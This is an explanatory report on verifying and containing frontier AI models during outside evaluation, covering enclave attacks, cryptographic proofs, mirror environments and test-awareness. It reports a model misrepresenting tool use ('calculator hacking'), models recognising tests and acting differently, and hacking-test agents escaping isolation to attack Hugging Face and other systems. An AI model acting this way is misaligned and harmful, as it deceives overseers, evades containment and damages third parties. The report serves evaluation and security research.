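The formal part of the ICML paper is a threat model, which defines who might attack the system and what the system is meant to prevent. The paper also analyses the remaining risks and describes three ways to divide control of the machines, so that a developer can choose whom to trust. This work defines what an implementation would have to achieve, but provides no evidence that one does. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the instrumentation still has to be built and tested.

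One early trial suggests the instrumentation is feasible. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves across eight GPUs. Pour Demain copied out the model's internal activity with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The enclave protection slowed the runs by about a third. However, GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so the trial put no developer's secrets at risk. McCann-Sayles and Verma also work for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

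### What an export limit guarantees

Limiting how much data leaves an enclave gives the developer an unusually firm guarantee, because the limit holds whatever method a thief uses. If the enclave releases N bits, those bits can take at most 2ᴺ values, so nobody can use them alone to tell apart more than 2ᴺ possible sets of weights.

A trillion one-byte weights take up 1 terabyte. Exporting them at 10 megabytes a day, ten times the limit assumed earlier for a supervised room, would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A thief could export at most 600 megabytes, or 0.06 per cent of the weights, during an evaluation of 60 working days. Even if the thief compressed the model to half its size, exporting all of it would take about 137 years.

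Suppose the model's internal activity at one layer is a list, or vector, of 10,000 two-byte numbers. Each vector is 20 kilobytes, so the daily limit allows 500, enough to cover every layer of a 100-layer model for five word pieces. As in a supervised room, evaluators would have to do most of their analysis inside. They could average the activity over thousands of harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones and export the difference as a single vector. They could also export one four-byte score per prompt, which would allow 2.5 million prompts a day.

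The limit doesn't protect small parts of a model nearly so well. A layer may multiply its input vector, x, by a square table of weights, W, to produce an output vector

y = Wx.

If both vectors have 10,000 entries, W contains 100 million weights. An evaluator who collects 10,000 independent inputs and the matching outputs can solve for every weight. Exporting those 20,000 vectors would take 40 days, and each day's files would look like ordinary research data. If the evaluator could solve for W inside the enclave, exporting it would take 10 days.

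Allowing only averages wouldn't prevent this, because the average output is still W times the average input. The exit rules could instead block vectors from both sides of the same layer, or allow only scores. Even a single exported vector reveals the model's width, which OpenAI asked researchers not to publish for gpt-3.5-turbo. A developer therefore needs to limit the kinds of results that may leave, as well as their size.

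### Attacks on enclaves

An export limit helps only if all the data leaves by the approved exit. In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks that get around the limit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker places a small device between a server's memory and its socket.

Both attacks exploit a shortcut in how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. For instance, if a memory cell holds only "yes" or "no", an observer sees two encrypted values and can read the cell once they learn what one of them means. An earlier Intel enclave for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Fixing the current chips would require changing the hardware.

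The device used in the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000 in standard parts, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers said they had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign a false report for an unprotected program. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which relies on an enclave in the main processor.

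The chip makers don't dispute that the attack works. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning it never promised protection against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD is not completely consistent, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, beginning in December 2025, for another flaw that requires physical access, which the company chose to address as an extra layer of defence.

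*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way, and proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the evidence from the chip. But guards only keep out strangers. When the developer owns the data centre, as Google did in the Gemini trial, the guards work for the developer, and the evaluator needs protection from the people who can open the server.

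Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, and that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not read it. TEE.fail contradicts both statements, because a host who is willing to open a server can carry out the attack without the chip maker's help. The attack works on TDX, the Intel technology that the Gemini trial used.

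Some attacks don't require physically tampering with the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a flaw that allowed a malicious cloud host to read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge attestation reports. The host did this through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, so the attack falls within that model's scope. The researchers say AMD has released fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system of trust fails if that secret leaks.

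A host may also learn something from encrypted memory without decrypting it. The TDXRay project recorded which parts of memory an Intel enclave used and when. In one demonstration, researchers worked out a user's prompts by tracking memory use while a language model's software split the text into word pieces. The same method would expose an evaluator's secret questions. AMD's document, also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as already known and out of scope, and recommends that programmers write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

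France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves have vulnerabilities and lack security certifications, but still considers them a significant additional defence. For AI evaluations, that probably means using enclaves alongside contracts, a neutral host and control over who can physically access the machines.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

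Cryptography can protect an evaluation without a special chip. In secure multi-party computation, several computers compute on a secret that none of them can read alone. For example, the developer could split a weight of 7 into 1,204 and −1,197 and give one number to each of two computers. Neither computer can learn anything about the weight from its number alone if the developer chooses the split at random from a suitable range. Each computer can add its shares of different secrets without contacting the other.

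Multiplication is harder. To multiply two secrets, x and y, the computers use shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c, prepared in advance. They reveal only x − a and y − b to each other, which look random, and then calculate shares of

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives xy. Each multiplication requires each computer to send two numbers to the other, or 16 bytes if each number takes eight bytes. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every word piece, so the simple method would require each computer to send 112 gigabytes to produce one piece. Disguising each weight once and reusing the disguised value saves most of this traffic, but a language model also uses operations other than addition and multiplication, and these need many more exchanges. The secrecy depends on the two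 computers' owners not colluding.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the exchanges by letting a single computer calculate on data it can't decrypt, but each calculation takes far more work than it would on unencrypted data. None of the trials above used either method to hide the model or the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, Com(W), a short string that fixes the weights, W, without disclosing them. For each prompt, x, it returns an answer, y, and a proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) sets out the public statement as

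(A, x, y, Com(W)),

where A is the model's architecture. The proof shows that running A with the committed weights on x gives exactly y. The developer can run the model in its own building, and the checker doesn't have to trust the hardware. However, A is public in this scheme, and many developers treat their architecture as a secret.

The paper's main point is that a developer could commit to trivial weights that need far less computing than a real model. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the developer used the weights it committed to. Evaluators would therefore have to test the committed model themselves. Proofs could then show that the public service was still using the same weights, which an attestation from a separate test machine cannot do.

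The proofs take a long time because the developer has to turn every step of the model's arithmetic into equations. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) calculates that a single proof for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would involve more than a billion equations. Wang instead proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, which greatly reduces the memory needed.

Three other papers give times for larger models. *DiFR* (2025) collects earlier results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM, a well-known system, and compares it with a faster scheme. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for several small models.

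| System | Model size | Time to produce a proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose compiler (2025) | 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per word piece | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 seconds for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1 to 2 billion | 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 word pieces | *zkLLMPoT* |

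The tests differ in hardware and in what the proofs cover, so the times aren't strictly comparable. Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. zkLLM's proof for the 7-billion-weight model takes 2.4 seconds to check.

*DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for an answer of 2,000 word pieces. That is probably much too high, because it assumes a new commitment and a new proof for every piece. A developer needs to commit to a fixed set of weights only once. It could also prove a single pass over the finished answer, because a language model can score every position in it at once.

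The faster scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI* records a run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the user can check it in about 12 milliseconds. But it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with one about how much internal activity differs between models. Its proofs also contain some of the model's activity and weights, so it is a poor fit for a developer that wants to keep everything secret.

Slow proofs could still be useful for spot checks. Suppose a developer secretly answers 5 per cent of its customers' prompts with a cheaper model. An evaluator waits until the answers have arrived, picks 60 at random and asks for proofs. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for that answer. The developer also has to fix in advance the random choices the model makes when it picks words. At 388 seconds each,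 the 60 proofs would take about six and a half hours.

That calculation is for a model with 7 billion weights, and the leading closed models are probably far larger. In the *zkLLMPoT* tests, the commitment took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate held for a trillion weights, the developer would need 34 to 39 hours to make the commitment, which is acceptable because it does this only once per model. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger, but none of these papers reports a proof for a model close to a trillion weights.

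## Mirror environments and whether the copy matches the deployed system

A proof that a developer ran the right weights covers only one part of the production system. A mirror environment has to copy the rest as well.

### What a mirror has to copy

Engineers can get at least eight layers of the copy wrong. One is numerical precision, the number of bits a server uses for each weight and each arithmetic step. Providers often round the weights to fewer bits (quantization) to save memory and time.

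| Layer | Example of a mismatch | Test results that change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An earlier version of the model, or a variant tuned for the test | Nearly all of them, including dangerous skills and refusals |
| Numerical precision | 4-bit weights on one side, 16-bit on the other | Scores on long or difficult tasks; the rate of rare answers |
| Serving software and hardware | Different chips, or different code for picking words | Garbled or wrong answers; response times; capacity |
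| System instructions | A missing paragraph of the developer's standing instructions | Refusals; tone; use of tools |
| Safety filters | Filters switched off or set to an older threshold | Success rate of attacks; harmless requests wrongly blocked |
| Tools | A search tool that returns canned pages | Success on long tasks; harmful actions; obedience to malicious text on web pages |
| Stored data | Empty memory and no customer documents | Leaks of personal data; attacks hidden in stored files |
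| Traffic | One test prompt at a time instead of the usual mixture | How often misbehaviour occurs; behaviour under load; abuse detection |

A mismatch can make the live system look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, testers will overestimate how easily an attacker could get a harmful answer if the mirror lacks the live system's filters, and they will underestimate the danger from malicious instructions on the web if the mirror's search tool returns only harmless pages.

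Few tests need all eight layers. An evaluator who wants to know how much traffic a service can take needs the right hardware and realistic requests, but random weights would do almost as well as the real ones if the answers had the usual length. A test of the worst a model could do leaves out the filters. (Even a perfect mirror of the finished model would not answer Apollo's worry that a model may have learned to hide its scheming earlier in training.)

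### Duplicated and replayed traffic

Engineers can send a mirror realistic requests by copying live ones as they arrive, a technique known as shadow traffic. Pan's blog post *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* describes the usual arrangement, in which a gateway in front of the service sends each request to the live model and a copy to the mirror. The customer sees only the live model's answer. A logging system stores both answers, and a separate program compares them later. Two good answers to the same question rarely have the same wording, so Pan suggests checking every pair for simple faults, such as a broken format, and having another model judge only 1 or 2 per cent of the pairs.

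Duplication works less well after the first message of a conversation, because the customer's second message responds to the live model's answer, which may differ from the mirror's. Tools cause a worse problem. If the mirror had a working email account, a duplicated request to send an email would send it twice.

The alternative is to record requests and replay them later. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next answer. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. After the newer model's release, they repeated the count on real traffic. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the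 outcome, but made the comparisons for three earlier models retrospectively.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only some of these categories of misbehaviour. On those, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. However, the replay's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

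The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The requests and the model now matched the live service, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment. They found that the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and that with a perfect copy the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They mainly suspected the software that generated the answers, which differed from the live version and which they have since changed. OpenAI's estimate for this behaviour was badly wrong even though the company had the right weights, real requests and full access to its own servers.

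Tools are the hardest layer to replay, because a file or website may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model could do damage if it used the real tools. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model was then used to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with all of them, when guessing would give 50 per cent. However, the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect more differences.

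Replay is also likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails this way on average once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing such a failure.

### Whose requests are they?

The most realistic test traffic is also full of names, health problems and business secrets. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. These precautions made the copy less complete, since the main experiments left out business accounts, API customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The software can also miss identifying details. If it missed some in one conversation out of 1,000, then 1,300 out of 1.3 million conversations would still identify their users.

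A user who lets OpenAI learn from a chat hasn't necessarily agreed to let outside evaluators read it. The evaluators could send their grading program to the developer and receive only totals, as in the training-data search at EleutherAI, but they would have to trust that the totals were accurate.

Outside evaluators could also use public conversations. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these through each of three newer models, their estimates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64 per cent of cases, the replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is useful to outsiders without access to private logs, but WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models because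 it came from ChatGPT.

### Three ways to check that two systems are the same

The simplest check is to compare hashes, as attestation does. If two weight files have the same hash, they are the same file for all practical purposes. Engineers can also hash the serving software, the standing instructions and the filter settings. But a mismatch doesn't show how much the difference matters, because even correcting a typo changes the hash.

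Matching files can still produce different answers, because computers round their results and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The order may depend on the server's chip and on how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on an open model with the usual randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove much of this variation, but only if the hardware stays the same.

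Evaluators can allow for rounding by comparing output probabilities. With grey-box access, they can collect log-probabilities from the mirror and the live service and see how far apart they are. *DiFR* describes a method for evaluators who receive only the text. A model gives each possible word piece i a score, ℓᵢ. One common way to pick the next piece is to add a random number, gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and to choose the piece with the highest total:

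zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

The random numbers come from a starting value, the seed. If the live service discloses its seed, the mirror can recreate the same random numbers and work out which piece the service should have chosen. The checker then calculates

δ = z(expected piece) − z(piece received).

Suppose the scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, the random numbers are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and T is 1. The totals are 5.1, 5.2 and 2.2, so the expected answer is "no". If the service answered "yes", δ is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it answered "maybe", δ is 3.0, and something else is wrong.

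In the tests, more than 98 per cent of word pieces matched exactly when both sides followed the rules, and 300 pieces were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The method worked less well when the two sides used different GPUs. For one model, ordinary differences between the chips were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The checker also needs a trusted copy of the model, which an outside evaluator of a closed model would have only inside a clean room or an enclave.

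An evaluator who has no scores or seeds can compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed the test behind the audit in which 11 of 31 Llama services differed from Meta's published weights. In simulations, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each from both systems. They counted the positions at which two continuations had the same word piece. Suppose two continuations from the first system match at 10 positions on average, two from the second also match at 10, but one from each matches at only 8. The measure of difference is

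10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4.

If the systems are the same, the measure should be near zero. To see how large it could get by chance, the tester can randomly split all the continuations into two piles many times and recalculate it each time.

With this small number of samples, the test detected quantization or hidden watermarks 77 per cent of the time in the median case. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, though such a small difference may not matter to most evaluators. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. Some services differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have.

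### How many prompts does a comparison take?

A general test of sameness may show that two systems differ without showing whether the difference affects safety. An evaluator who cares about refusals can measure them directly. Suppose a mirror refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and the evaluator wants to know whether the live service refuses only 97 per cent. The number of prompts needed on each side is

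n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.03)/0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second bracket measures how much the two refusal rates vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference between them. That difference of one percentage point would mean that the live service answers 50 per cent more harmful requests than the mirror does.

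Detecting a difference of half a point instead of one raises the number of prompts needed to about 13,800. The evaluator can use fewer prompts by sending the same ones to both systems and counting only the disagreements. If the systems disagree on 2 per cent of prompts, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect a one-point difference.

A test with 20 prompts would rarely find a difference between the two systems even if one existed, so finding no difference doesn't prove that they are the same. An evaluator should first decide how large a difference would be acceptable and then try to show that the true difference is smaller. If both systems refuse 98 per cent of requests, the evaluator needs about 3,400 prompts on each system to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that their refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point.

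An occasional fault is far harder to find this way. Suppose 0.8 per cent of live requests go to a faulty server that refuses 88 per cent of harmful requests instead of 98. The overall refusal rate falls by 0.08 percentage points, and the evaluator would need about 490,000 prompts on each side to detect the change.

### Anthropic's serving faults

The 0.8 per cent in that example comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes faults that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. An evaluator who ran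 a whole test as one conversation in early August would probably have missed the fault, however many questions they asked.

A second fault occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third arose because some steps ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit. This could produce different results for which word piece was most probable, and sometimes the best candidate was lost. Anthropic had worked around the symptom in December 2024. Its engineers later removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. That bug appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

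Each fault lay in the software that served the models, so a check of the weights would probably have found nothing wrong. A mirror might not have reproduced the faults either. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the second fault affected only one kind. A mirror on another chip, or one with debugging tools running, could have run without errors.

Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The company decided to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems". Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the details of this account, but the company has little to gain from exaggerating how long it overlooked its own faults.

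### Chatbot Arena and the variants of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked highly there, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version to the ranking.

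Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site before the release of Llama 4. They argued that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains from luck as well as quality. If 27 identical models were scored with a random error of about 10 points each, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model of their own, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

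Arena disputes much of this, replying that the error ranges of the two scores overlap, that any provider may test several variants, and that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and then fades as new votes come in. The criticism of the simulation seems fair, because the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that number themselves. They also report the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site, while Arena was defending its own reputation.

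For mirrors, the size of the advantage matters less than whether the version on the site is the one the public gets. Singh and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the two versions match, and for Llama 4 Maverick they did not. New votes cannot correct that error, because they rate the version on the site and not the one the public gets.

### Huawei's source code

The UK has much longer experience of trying to match what inspectors examine to what people use. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with UK security clearance could inspect the source code of its network equipment. But network operators run binaries, the machine-readable programs compiled from that code. Inspectors therefore learn little about the real equipment unless somebody can show that the code they inspected produced those binaries.

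The Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) reported in 2019 that it still could not be confident that Huawei's deployed software matched the source code the centre had inspected. Huawei's build process used outdated tools, some of which produced different output from the same code, and the centre couldn't recreate many of the computers on which Huawei had built its software. Inspectors had earlier reproduced one version of a product, for a while the only version known to match its source code, but no British operator could install it because it depended on other software that was incompatible with their networks.

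Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering, not Chinese state interference. Poor engineering may make a system as hard for an outsider to inspect as deliberate concealment would.

Huawei eventually made progress. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), it provided eight product builds in 2020 that inspectors could easily link to the source code, and it promised to do the same for all carrier products sold in the UK from December that year. By then the centre had been open for ten years. It had about 40 staff, government backing and the source code, which is more than AI evaluators usually have.

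### Can the model tell that it is in a mirror?

Even an exact copy of the software could give misleading results if the model recognises the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of this evaluation awareness: how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and how well it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The first measure is too low if the model notices a test but doesn't mention it. The second may overstate the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

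Replayed conversations do well on both measures. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from each kind of traditional evaluation, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The model mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of its answers to traditional tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. The rates for replayed conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since a replayed conversation is real up to the last answer.

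Replay doesn't help when evaluators want to see what a model does in a situation that rarely or never comes up. They have to invent the situation, and making it convincing is difficult. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make scenarios more realistic in Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. In the first, the model under test criticises each step of the scenario, and the auditor rewrites it to look more like real use. The second, which is closer to a mirror, places the model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in normal use.

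The model then saw an audit transcript and a real one and had to say which was more realistic. The table shows how often it picked the audit transcript. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit transcript half the time.

| Model | Ordinary audits | With rewritten steps | Ordinary coding audits | Inside real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
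| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them helped more, but the models still recognised most audits. Real coding software made little difference for three of the four models, which suggests that an accurate copy of the software is not enough if the scenario is unconvincing.

Greater realism also changed which misbehaviour appeared. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the harm was obvious in an ordinary audit, but was more likely to go along when the same harm was hidden in routine work in a realistic one. GPT-5.5 behaved better in realistic audits, partly because it no longer responded with drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Unrealistic tests can therefore exaggerate some dangers and hide others. The results don't show that awareness itself caused the changes, because Ahlqvist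 and colleagues altered the requests as well as their realism.

More direct experiments have produced conflicting results on how much awareness matters. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Other work suggests that a model may behave more safely because its training taught it about evaluations, even if it never mentions one. Evaluators who check only whether a model says it suspects a test would miss this.

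Developers have begun to use a model's awareness of being tested as a rough check on their tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in response to deployment prompts, and finds similar rates except in jailbreak attempts. The same check would suit a mirror environment, though it would miss any awareness the model doesn't state.

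Some tests may look like tests however accurate the copy is. A model that suddenly receives control of a power station, for example, has good reason to be suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* argues that results from such tests still apply to real use if the same task would make the model equally suspicious there. This argument works for suspicion caused by the task, but not for suspicion caused by a flaw in the mirror, such as a website that never changes.

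### Could evaluators leave live systems alone?

If mirrors were good enough, a developer could refuse all outside tests on its live service without weakening the evaluation. The argument has three premises:

1. A developer can make a mirror equivalent to the live system.
2. It can prove the equivalence to an outsider.
3. No important risk exists only in live use.

The first premise is doubtful because a live service doesn't stay the same. It runs on several kinds of hardware, its load changes by the minute, and engineers keep adjusting it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, perhaps because OpenAI changed the standing instructions during that time. Engineers also can't deliberately copy a fault they don't know about.

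A defender of mirrors can answer that a test needs only a copy close enough for its purpose. *The reality gap*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls the demand for a perfect clone of a digital platform disproportionate and often technically infeasible. It recommends measuring the gap instead. For example, if a marketplace's ownership of a product strongly affects search rankings on the live site but hardly matters in the test copy, the copy is missing something important. Oxera advises companies on such disputes and would benefit from more work of this kind, but the advice is sensible. A developer could also let the evaluator pick a few servers at random from the live pool and take them out of service for the test. The test would then include any unknown faults in those servers, but not errors in routing. The first premise therefore holds for many tests of what a model says,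 provided someone measures the gap, but is doubtful for faults that depend on traffic.

The second premise is hard to establish because the developer controls both systems and attestation covers only the test machine. A dishonest developer could also recognise the evaluator's prompts on the live service and send them to the model used in the mirror. Huawei's inspectors had the source code and still needed years to link it to the equipment in use.

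Evaluators can get around some of this by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the live answers with the mirror's. Because this check uses the live service, the argument for mirrors can show only that live systems need never face intrusive tests, not that they need never be queried. This is a small concession, since the comparison adds little load. If each of 3,800 prompts took 20 seconds of one server's time, the comparison would occupy 100 servers for about 13 minutes, and the evaluator could spread it over a week.

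The third premise is the weakest. Anthropic's routing fault arose from how live traffic reached different servers, so a mirror with a single server would not have reproduced the fault. A mirror also leaves out the staff who are supposed to notice an attack, which is why European regulators insist on testing banks' live systems. Users adapt too, and share new attacks that a recording of last month's requests would not include.

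A developer can also watch for such problems in live use without anyone attacking the service. It can release a new version to a few customers first, monitor the results and encourage complaints. However, user reports led Anthropic to its faults only after weeks of degraded answers, and waiting for complaints is a poor plan when the first failure could be serious. Continuously sending ordinary test questions to the live service, as Anthropic decided to do, should catch some of these faults sooner. Outside evaluators could do the same with only a customer's access, but testing whether staff notice an attack would need the developer's consent and a control team.

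## Keeping the model under test inside the environment

A mirror with working tools is more realistic than one with canned web pages, but the tools also let the model act on the outside world. The test environment therefore needs containment to stop the model from acting on anything beyond the test, as well as a clean room to stop people from carrying secrets out.

An environment can protect the weights from theft but fail to keep the model inside, or the reverse. Suppose guards search everyone who leaves a supervised room, and the computer inside has an internet connection so that the model can install software, but can send out no more than 10 megabytes of data a day. The weights are fairly safe, because exporting them at that rate would take centuries. But an attempt to log in to a stranger's server might take only a kilobyte, and the limit would allow 10,000 of those a day. A computer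 without any network connection keeps the model in, but if it stands in an open office, anyone can unplug the drive and leave with the weights.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that models had acted on real outside systems during tests. The tests all measured hacking ability, and evaluators often run such tests without a model's safety filters. A barrier failed at OpenAI, somebody had left a connection open by mistake in the tests run by the security company Irregular, and AISI had opened a connection on purpose.

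### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on its own research computers. The models had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI intended each agent (one copy of a model working on one task) to work alone. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, on 21 July.

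Neither form of isolation held. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details. They also got into a customer's application hosted on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found that they had also used four accounts on four other services. It reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

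Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke in, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. When the package service broke down on 4 July, staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The evidence comes from OpenAI, because it had left its own handling of the incident out of the outside researchers' assignment, but it had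 little reason to invent evidence against itself.

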